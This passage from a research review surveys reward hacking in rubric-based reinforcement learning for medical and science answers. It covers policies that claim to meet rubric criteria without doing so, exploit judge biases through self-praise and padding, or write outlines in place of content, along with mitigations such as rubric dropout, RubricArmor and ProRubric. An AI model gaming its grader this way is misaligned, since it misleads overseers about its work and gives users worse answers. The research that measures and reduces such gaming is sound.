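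*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of the second mistake. A patient asks how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

They also tested how much such credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met one criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the original credits were probably undeserved, which would have left little to delete. Even so, deleting the required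 content changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts surprisingly little.

When a judge gives one answer too much credit, it can change which answers GRPO reinforces. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.55, so training reinforces the first two. If the judge wrongly adds 0.3 to the last answer, the average rises to 0.625, and training reinforces the worst answer and discourages the second best.

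The regrading shows that judge error and falling quality can occur together. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the reward and showed that a judge's bias can cause quality to fall. Rubric training with an ordinary judge raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When answers that praised themselves earned a bonus of 0.5, the score fell to 36.1, below its starting value. The policy took about 460 steps to start exploiting this bonus, compared with 68 for one that rewarded phrases of blessing. A natural bias would rarely be this large or consistent, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary training.

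### Claims of compliance in science answers

How leniently a judge grades can also depend on its instructions. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a policy for rubric training on RubricHub's science prompts. In the first, the policy imitated complete answers from a larger model that was shown the rubric and told to maximize its score. In the second, on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both policies were then trained with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the training judge.

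The policy that had imitated complete answers learned to describe a good answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a probability distribution from statistical physics, it wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks and gave 0.648 to the other policy, which wrote out formulas.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the first policy's answers. The researchers had the original grader, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged answers under new instructions that ruled out credit for claims alone and required a supporting quotation for each content criterion. The policy's average score, including the answers that weren't flagged, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new verdicts, and checking that the quotations contained real content removed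 only another 0.018.

The score of the policy prepared with distillation fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. This is a weak control, because the judge regraded only the 1.7% of the policy's answers that the search flagged. The comparison therefore can't show how many points ordinary, honest answers would lose under the stricter instructions.

Both scores also come from answers to training prompts. On held-out science prompts, where GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with similar instructions, the gap between the two recipes was much smaller: 0.682 against 0.735 for a 3-billion-parameter policy and 0.815 against 0.829 for a 7-billion-parameter one. But GPT-4o-mini graded very generously in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, so it may have missed some of the empty answers here.

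Dropping the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In a second run, the larger model had to write a complete answer using the rubric, but the policy that imitated it later began to produce outlines, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications" instead of the discussion itself. Regrading cut its score from 0.677 to 0.362. The outlines closely resemble the overviews that Viswanathan and colleagues saw in their early checklist experiments.

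### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Better judging can't fix a rubric that leaves out an important quality. To check for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judge models compare the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the starting policy on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they couldn't.

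These are the average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The instructions for rubric-free judging penalize this heavily, because an answer with five or more false claims gets the lowest correctness rating, however many true claims it contains. The judge must also rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. As the policy met more of the rubric's content requirements, its answers contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20 within prompts), but the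 share of claims that were false didn't rise (−0.01). So the lower correctness rating may largely reflect longer answers rather than less reliable statements. Extra false claims can still harm a patient, but a judge with different instructions might weigh them against the extra useful content.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much the judging instructions can affect the results. They trained the same starting policy on RubricHub's medical prompts with several rewards and used the rubric-free instructions of Mahmoud and colleagues to judge the answers. One trained policy, whose answers averaged 6,700 characters, beat the starting policy on only 20.7% of prompts under those instructions but on 88.6% under a different set. They didn't publish the win rate under the second set for a policy trained with the standard rubric reward, so it is unclear whether the 78.4%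 preference for the starting policy would hold under those instructions.

The preference was also much weaker on HealthBench conversations. Where both kinds of judging produced a clear winner, the rubric-free judges preferred the starting policy on 57% of prompts, and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. Those rubrics can't explain the rubric-free ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on them and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that answers to these prompts became only two thirds longer.

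In science, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge won 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons. GPT-5.4 rated it 0.31 points below the starting policy overall, so training with the better judge avoided most of the 1.65-point drop measured after training with GPT-4o-mini.

### Rewarding what is present and penalizing what should be absent

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics cause this problem because they mostly reward additions. A *presence criterion* rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. An *absence criterion* requires an answer to avoid something undesirable, such as a false statement or an invented rule. When a language model sorted 12,956 medical criteria from RubricHub, presence criteria accounted for 90.2% of the total weight. About half of the weight was for making one specific statement. On HealthBench, the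 share of presence criteria was 76.1%.

Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria that the policy met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This pattern fits the explanation that the balance of the rubric caused the longer answers, but doesn't prove it.

Ryu and colleagues tested increasing the weight of the absence criteria. They also tried adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge during training, and GPT-5.4 did the final grading. Coverage is the share of the rubric that an answer satisfies.

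| Training reward | Win rate against starting policy | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 22.6% | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |
| Judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |

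Shifting the weights barely helped, and on HealthBench it lowered the win rate from 7.1% to 6.3%. The imbalance in weight therefore can't be the whole explanation. A more basic difficulty is that rubric writers can only write criteria against errors they foresee.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives an example from medical coding, where diagnoses are turned into standard codes. One answer listed an external cause code, which records how an injury happened, as the main diagnosis. The coding rules forbid this, but the answer met all four criteria because the rubric only required the code to appear.

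The reward that worked best for Ryu and colleagues doesn't need a list of possible errors. It splits an answer into units of about one sentence and has the judge decide whether each is both necessary and factually correct. Precision $P$ is the share of units that pass. The basic version of the reward combines $P$ with coverage $R$ through their harmonic mean:

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.32, while one with 60% of each scores 0.60. Precision drops with every needless sentence, whereas a general criterion against padding counts only once. This probably explains why the new reward kept answers short when the general criteria did not. The improvement in win rate may be overstated, since the instructions for the final comparison also favour short answers.

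*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in medicine and attributes much of it to how the verdicts are added up.

### When to stop training

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs the rubric but no judge. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's instructions and let it write an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. They then compute how probable that answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric in view. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference in log-probability per token:

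$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

If the tokens have an average log-probability of −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Those answers are a demanding target, because in medicine the reference judges gave the untrained policy 75% when it could see the rubric, and training with GPT-4o-mini never brought it above 38% without the rubric.

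Across the four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at step 250 was best by both measures, although the training reward was still rising. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best value lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the reference score, while stopping at the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. Using the gap to decide when to stop therefore had a small practical benefit.

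The gap can show that a weak judge's rewards have stopped improving the policy, but it can't show that the rubric is incomplete, because its target answers follow the same rubric, including any incentive to pad. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving even though rubric-free judges ended up preferring the starting policy.

### How far to trust the reference judges

Verdicts from medical and science experts, about 3,200 in each field, provide some support for the reference judges. Against these verdicts, the three reference judges had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so there is no reason here to think the reference judges were more accurate. Some of the 15–28% exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be ordinary disagreement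 between equally good judges. The answers in this check came from GPT-4 models, so it also doesn't show how well any of the judges handle answers from a policy trained against a rubric.

Rubric-free judges can disagree much more sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of science comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. Answers that fool a training judge can also fool a reference judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge error, describes policies trained with reasoning judges that produced such answers and reached an 89.6% win rate in creative writing. The three judges in the medical comparison all preferred the starting policy, each on 68–73% of prompts, but they had the same instructions.

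Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, and their margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the 26-point rise in the exploitation rate, especially since it recurred with larger policies, but it could more easily explain the 1.5-point decline on HealthBench.

They also didn't train a policy with a preference reward model, so the experiment shows that rubric rewards can be over-optimized, but not that they are worse than learned preferences. The overall-preference reward of Ryu and colleagues doesn't provide that comparison either, because it came from a prompted judge that compared each new answer with one from the starting policy, which is almost the same comparison as the final test.

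## Quality on new benchmarks as rubric training continues

Mahmoud and colleagues saw a small decline on HealthBench late in training when a weak judge supplied the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) evaluated longer runs on benchmarks outside the training data. They found a much larger decline in science and tested a low-overhead way to reduce it.

They used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the medical policies on HealthBench Hard and the science policies on 368 ResearchQA questions not in the training data. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the test answers. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, so using it to grade every training answer would have been expensive.

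### RubricHub's prompts and criteria

The training prompts came from RubricHub, which also supplied the data for the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe a set of about 110,000 prompts. Medicine and science each make up 27.1%, and the rest cover instruction following, writing and chat. Language models write the rubrics in three stages:

- A model drafts criteria from the prompt, a sample answer and general principles for good rubrics.
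- Another step merges the drafts of several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.
- A model then studies two strong answers and adds harder criteria, meant to separate exceptional answers from excellent ones.

The resulting rubrics are long, with about 30 criteria for a typical medical prompt. Even a simple question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury, has 16 criteria. Some of these require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, while another requires a brief, direct statement. A policy can meet many criteria like these with headings and stock phrases.

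When Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, its HealthBench score rose quickly and then levelled off, with no decline. But they used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge and penalized very long answers. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached only 60.3% instead of 66.2%.

They also report that training on the science rubrics raised the base model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 38.8% to 58.4%, compared with 51.1% for Alibaba's finished assistant in its non-thinking mode. Some of the gain probably came from the base model learning to work through a question and give its answer in the expected form. Their ResearchQA scores are harder to interpret because some of RubricHub's science prompts come from that benchmark. Yang and colleagues found 335 of ResearchQA's 703 validation questions in the training data and excluded them from their results.

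### The two judges' scores over 600 steps

For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, both judges' scores on HealthBench Hard rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell to 46%. Neither decline showed in the training reward, which averaged 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science over the last 200 steps.

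At step 600, GPT-4o-mini gave the policies credit for 87.7% of the medical criteria and 89.5% of the science criteria, excluding criteria that subtract points. Claude rejected nearly half of those credits and rarely gave credit that GPT-4o-mini had withheld (2.5% of criteria in medicine and 0.1% in science).

The two judges' scores must have diverged because the answers changed in a way that the judges treated differently. A fixed bias in either judge can't explain the divergence. If GPT-4o-mini always gave 20 points too many, its whole curve would be 20 points higher, but the gap would stay the same as training continued. Poor transfer to a new benchmark can't explain it either, because both judges applied the same criteria to the same answers.

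The most likely explanation is that the policies learned to write what GPT-4o-mini overrates. If a judge accepts a heading in place of the required content, its scores become more inflated as the policy writes more headings. Late in training, the science policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit. But the curves would look the same if Claude underrated long, repetitive answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone can't rule this out, and they didn't have people grade the answers.

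Fan and Yoon found a similar divergence with other reference judges, which makes it less likely that the divergence comes from a quirk of Claude's. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's own rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. Both times, the training reward rose while the score on held-out conversations fell. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the held-out scoring, and a criterion counted as met only when all three agreed that it was.

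Rubric scores on ResearchQA don't always collapse during training. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's science prompts, using a judge chosen for its agreement with frontier models. The model's rubric score on ResearchQA, as graded by GPT-5.4, rose from 48.3% to 64.4%. But in judging without a rubric, the trained model beat the starting model only 16.1% of the time. Comparing two judges that apply the same rubric can't detect this disagreement between rubric-based and rubric-free judging.

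### Comparison with preference reward models

Gao and colleagues found the same rise, peak and fall in quality with preference reward models. They plotted quality against the square root of the KL divergence rather than training steps. In their runs without a KL penalty, this square root grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so it is reasonable to compare the shapes of the curves.

The sizes of the declines aren't comparable. The gold scores are normalized outputs of a reward model, while the ResearchQA and HealthBench scores are shares of rubric points. The proxies also learned their grading from the gold scorer, but GPT-4o-mini didn't learn its grading from Claude. Yang and colleagues didn't train a policy with a preference reward model, so their curves can't show whether that kind of reward fails sooner than a rubric reward.

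### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues suspect that shortcuts persist because the same criteria earn points at every training step. Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, randomly leaves some of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, usually 30% or 50% of them, but always keeps at least three. The selection changes from step to step but is the same for all 16 answers to a prompt within a step. The benchmark tests still use every criterion.

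Suppose a rubric has six criteria worth 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points. Answer A meets the first three criteria, and answer B meets the first criterion and the last three, so A scores 0.7 on the full rubric and B scores 0.6.

| Criteria kept | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| First, second and sixth | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Third, fifth and sixth | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

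If each answer had its own selection, A might get 0.50 from the last row while B got 0.67 from the row above. GRPO would then favour B only because of which selection it drew. Using the same selection for all the answers prevents this.

On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. It adds noise, and adds most of it where an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between two answers' verdicts on criterion $k$ (1, 0 or −1) and $w_k$ the criterion's weight. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of one answer's lead over the other is

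$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

A lead of 4 points can come from one criterion worth 4 points or from four criteria worth 1 point each. With $f = 0.5$, the average lead is 2 points either way, but the lead from one criterion disappears half the time, while the lead from four disappears only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues hope this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than the learning of broadly better answers, though they offer the argument only as intuition.

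The 600 steps cover the training data only about 1.3 times, so the policy sees most prompts once or twice. Dropout therefore can't work mainly by varying the criteria for a given prompt. If the explanation is right, dropout probably works through generic criteria that recur across prompts, such as being well organized.

### How much of the decline remains

These are Claude's average scores over steps 400–600, in percent:

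| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropout changed the peak scores by at most 1 point in medicine and about 3 in science. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout, so about three quarters of the decline remained. The policy with dropout was still ahead when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes.

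Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the best late average with dropout. Luck accounts for part of a run's best score, but for far less than ten points. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't regrade answers often enough to find the peak.

The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. Yang and colleagues ran every setting only once, except the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which produced the 3.0-point gain. A second run of that setting scored 23.1%, no better than training without dropout, so two identical runs can differ by as much as the largest medical gain. In the table, dropout raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests a real benefit, but the size of the medical benefit is very uncertain.

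For the same reason, we can't tell from the medical results which dropout rate is best. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, rates from 20% to 50% gave scores between 28.5% and 30.1%, and a rate of 60% gave 27.7%. Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. It scored 27.0%, 1.2 points below ordinary training. They argue that such weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. That is plausible, but one run of a modified version of POW3R is weak evidence for it.

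At step 600, the gains were largest on criteria that require substance. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science policy met 55.9% of the criteria that require a comparison, up from 41.9%. The share it met of those that require an example rose less, from 59.5% to 63.4%. In medicine, the share of context-awareness criteria met rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while the share for communication criteria barely changed.

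### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same statement. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow has three criteria about the injury becoming rare after age 5. If each drops out with probability $f$, all three drop out with probability $f^3$, so at a rate of one half, at least one still rewards the statement 87.5% of the time. On saved science answers, dropping half of the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward.

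*Block dropout* keeps or removes such criteria together. Before training, an embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, and comparing the vectors shows how similar the criteria are in meaning. Criteria whose similarity to each other is above a threshold form a block, so block dropout now removes the three about age together about half the time.

At the same dropout rate, block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine. The 2.8-point lead again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and Yang and colleagues calculated it against the weaker of the two ordinary runs. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces that lead to just under 1 point. All six published comparisons favour block dropout, but the typical advantage is small compared with the variation between runs.

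### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout makes a rubric's flaws harder to exploit but doesn't remove them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RubricArmor, that tries to remove the flaws before training starts. A language model attacks the rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. One such answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it passes because the original rubric checks only the name.

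A quality judge that can't see the rubric then confirms that the defect is real and serious, and a repair model revises the criteria. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the revision kept the valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

The researchers used GRPO to train three policies on 2,000 everyday requests from WildChat, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. They then tested the policies on HealthBench Hard, which was not used in rubric generation or training. The scores are averages over five qualities, graded by GPT-4.1. They are higher than HealthBench Hard scores usually are because the researchers counted negative results as zero before averaging.

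| Policy | Untrained | First-draft rubrics | Best other rubric method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor improved every policy by 2.0 to 3.3 points, close to the gains that *Rubrics on Trial* found in a very similar test. Its lead over the best competing rubrics was only 0.6 to 1.5 points. All the competing rewards were rubrics, so the experiment doesn't compare RubricArmor with a preference reward model. The training judge and the final grader also come from the same model family, which may have inflated the gains over the untrained policies.

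The paper presents these gains as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, but the runs were too short to be a good test of this. With 128 prompts per update and three passes over the data, each policy received only about 47 updates. In the *Rubric Dropout* runs, quality was still rising at that point and peaked around step 200.

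## Clinical advice: how adding up criteria changes the result

Rubric dropout and RubricArmor both change which criteria count towards the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) keeps the criteria the same and changes how the judge's verdicts are combined into a single number. It argues that the usual weighted sum is a major reason rubric training can make medical answers worse.

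They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, running most settings three times. The training judge was Doubao-mini, a small ByteDance model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the finished policies. They didn't train a policy with a preference reward model, so the results compare ways of using a rubric and don't show whether a preference reward model would do better.

### Coverage and appropriateness

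The two main measures come from HealthBench, and neither was used in training. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, and it mostly reflects how many relevant points an answer includes. *Appropriateness* is the score on the 34 consensus criteria, of which about two apply to a typical conversation. These criteria test whether the answer handles the main decision well for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

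Training with a weighted sum raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary HealthBench score would see real progress by one medical standard but miss the large drop in appropriateness.

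Appropriateness fell from the start of training, whereas over-optimization usually begins after a period of improvement. In a repeat of the smaller policy's runs, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8, so there was no peak at which to stop training.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Of the two consensus criteria that apply, the first requires advice that is urgent enough without being alarming, with an emergency referral that isn't lost in a long text. The second requires the reply to ask about anything that would make this an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained policy's reply was 10,890 characters long, roughly 1,800 words, and DeepSeek graded it as failing both.

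DeepSeek is an imperfect substitute for a physician. Its macro F1 on HealthBench's validation set was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. Appropriateness also fell when two other models were used as judges, by 19 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and by 8 points with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. It is therefore much more certain that appropriateness declined than by how much.

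### How easy points make up for a missed decision

Suppose a rubric for the fever message has 10 points: 3 for clear guidance on when the baby needs emergency care, 2 for asking the baby's age, 1 for asking the temperature, and 1 each for four pieces of home-care advice, such as giving fluids. A short answer that meets only the first three criteria scores 0.6. A long answer that meets everything except the emergency guidance scores 0.7, so GRPO would favour the long answer.

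The emergency guidance is also harder to get right because it requires the model to reason about the case. The model can add a reminder about fluids to almost any answer. Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward no matter how difficult it is, so the easiest way to raise the reward is to add simple advice like the fluids reminder.

The researchers tested this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. For comparison, a paraphrase that kept the meaning raised it by 1.1 points. Deleting the key recommendation may have had little effect because some of the model's original answers already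 failed that criterion.

But the trained policy doesn't always omit the decision. In another of the paper's examples, it advises calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters. A criterion that checks only whether the advice is present would still give full credit. This failure looks more like a result of incomplete rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues blamed, than of easy points making up for a missed criterion.

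Ryu and colleagues show that the extra material can add little value. After training with a standard rubric reward, their medical policy finished an answer, signed off, and then wrote another answer, and it repeated this several times. In a science example, the policy reached the correct result and then added a verification step that contradicted it.

### Blind comparisons in four domains

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, everyday dialogue and writing. In each domain, two judges compared 300 pairs of answers from the trained and untrained policies without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the *untrained* policy. The percentages exclude ties and pairs where the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The counts give wins for the untrained and trained policies.

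| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% (136 to 71) | 93.6% (229 to 16) |
| Science | 1.2% (3 to 262) | 90.3% (151 to 15) |
| Dialogue | 24.3% (45 to 138) | 44.9% (81 to 99) |
| Writing | 0.0% (0 to 292) | 1.4% (4 to 266) |

The judges agree that rubric training made medical answers worse and writing much better. In dialogue, DeepSeek clearly preferred the trained policy, while GPT-5.6-luna's small preference could be due to chance.

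In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers, so whether rubric training appears to have improved or damaged them overall depends on the choice of judge. The evidence does support the narrower claim that the answers became more complete and less focused. Coverage on ResearchQA rose from 51.8 to 62.9, while the share of answers that passed DeepSeek's check for needless material and repetition fell by about 35 points. The added completeness seems to have outweighed the extra length in DeepSeek's judgments but not in GPT-5.6-luna's.

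GPQA-Diamond questions have known answers, so this disagreement doesn't arise there. The larger science policy's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 49.8%, so the training probably didn't make it worse at science. The smaller policy gained 3.6 points on average, but one of its three runs scored below the untrained model.

The researchers attribute the differences between domains to what each rubric rewards. They repeated the editing test in all four domains, this time also adding relevant but unrequested material. They measured appropriateness with four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user, avoiding needless material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

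| Domain | Appropriateness after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Many medical criteria only require a mention, so a policy can earn points with empty phrases or with real but unwanted detail. A typical science criterion requires a derivation, which a phrase can't supply, but real detail still earns points. This explains why medicine suffered most, but not why dialogue and writing moved in opposite directions, since their rubrics gave similar rewards for both kinds of addition. The researchers leave open why writing improved. They also note that the science rubrics are much shorter than the others, so results from four domains can't separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric's form.

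### Groups of criteria that count only as a whole

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, makes it harder to offset one failure with unrelated points. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. The paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is their total weight, the reward is roughly

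$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. In practice, the judge reads the paragraph and gives one verdict.

In the fever example, the emergency guidance and the two questions could form one group worth 6 points, and the home-care advice another worth 4. The short answer would still score 0.6, but the long one would drop from 0.7 to 0.4.

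Grouping also changes how many points each improvement adds. Suppose the policy gives clear emergency guidance 10% of the time and asks each question 90% of the time, independently. With grouping, raising the chance of clear guidance by 10 percentage points adds 0.49 points on average, instead of 0.30 under a weighted sum. The same increase for either question adds only about 0.05, because the group usually fails anyway for lack of clear guidance.

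One of the paper's examples shows the limits of this approach. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric sorts them into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The group scores are still added together, so an answer that fails to recognize the emergency can earn 174 of the 233 points, or 0.75. An answer also fails the emergency group if it omits advice not to eat or drink, so one that sends the user straight to hospital without that advice scores the same on this group as one that treats the injuries as minor.

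Other reward designs are stricter about critical failures. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, failing a single safety-critical criterion reduces the reward to zero, and models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria and still scored zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar rule for essential criteria. These rules stop easy points from making up for a dangerous mistake, but they can leave GRPO with many tied answers. When the ProRubric researchers merged each rubric into one group, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers had identical rewards.

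Two papers propose less drastic changes. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of which criteria depend on others, so that a criterion earns little credit if its prerequisite is probably unmet. *ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps a sum but subtracts points for incorrect content. This lowered the training reward but raised the average score on medical tests to 51.5, from 49.3 when each criterion was scored only as met or unmet.

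### What restored appropriateness

ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness to 36.8 and its coverage to 35.0, beating the weighted sum on both. This recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness, leaving the score far below the untrained model's 54.1. The blind judges disagreed on whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the untrained model's. DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

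These are the main medical results for the smaller policy, graded by DeepSeek:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| – with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| – with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| – with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
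| – with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| – with one general criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
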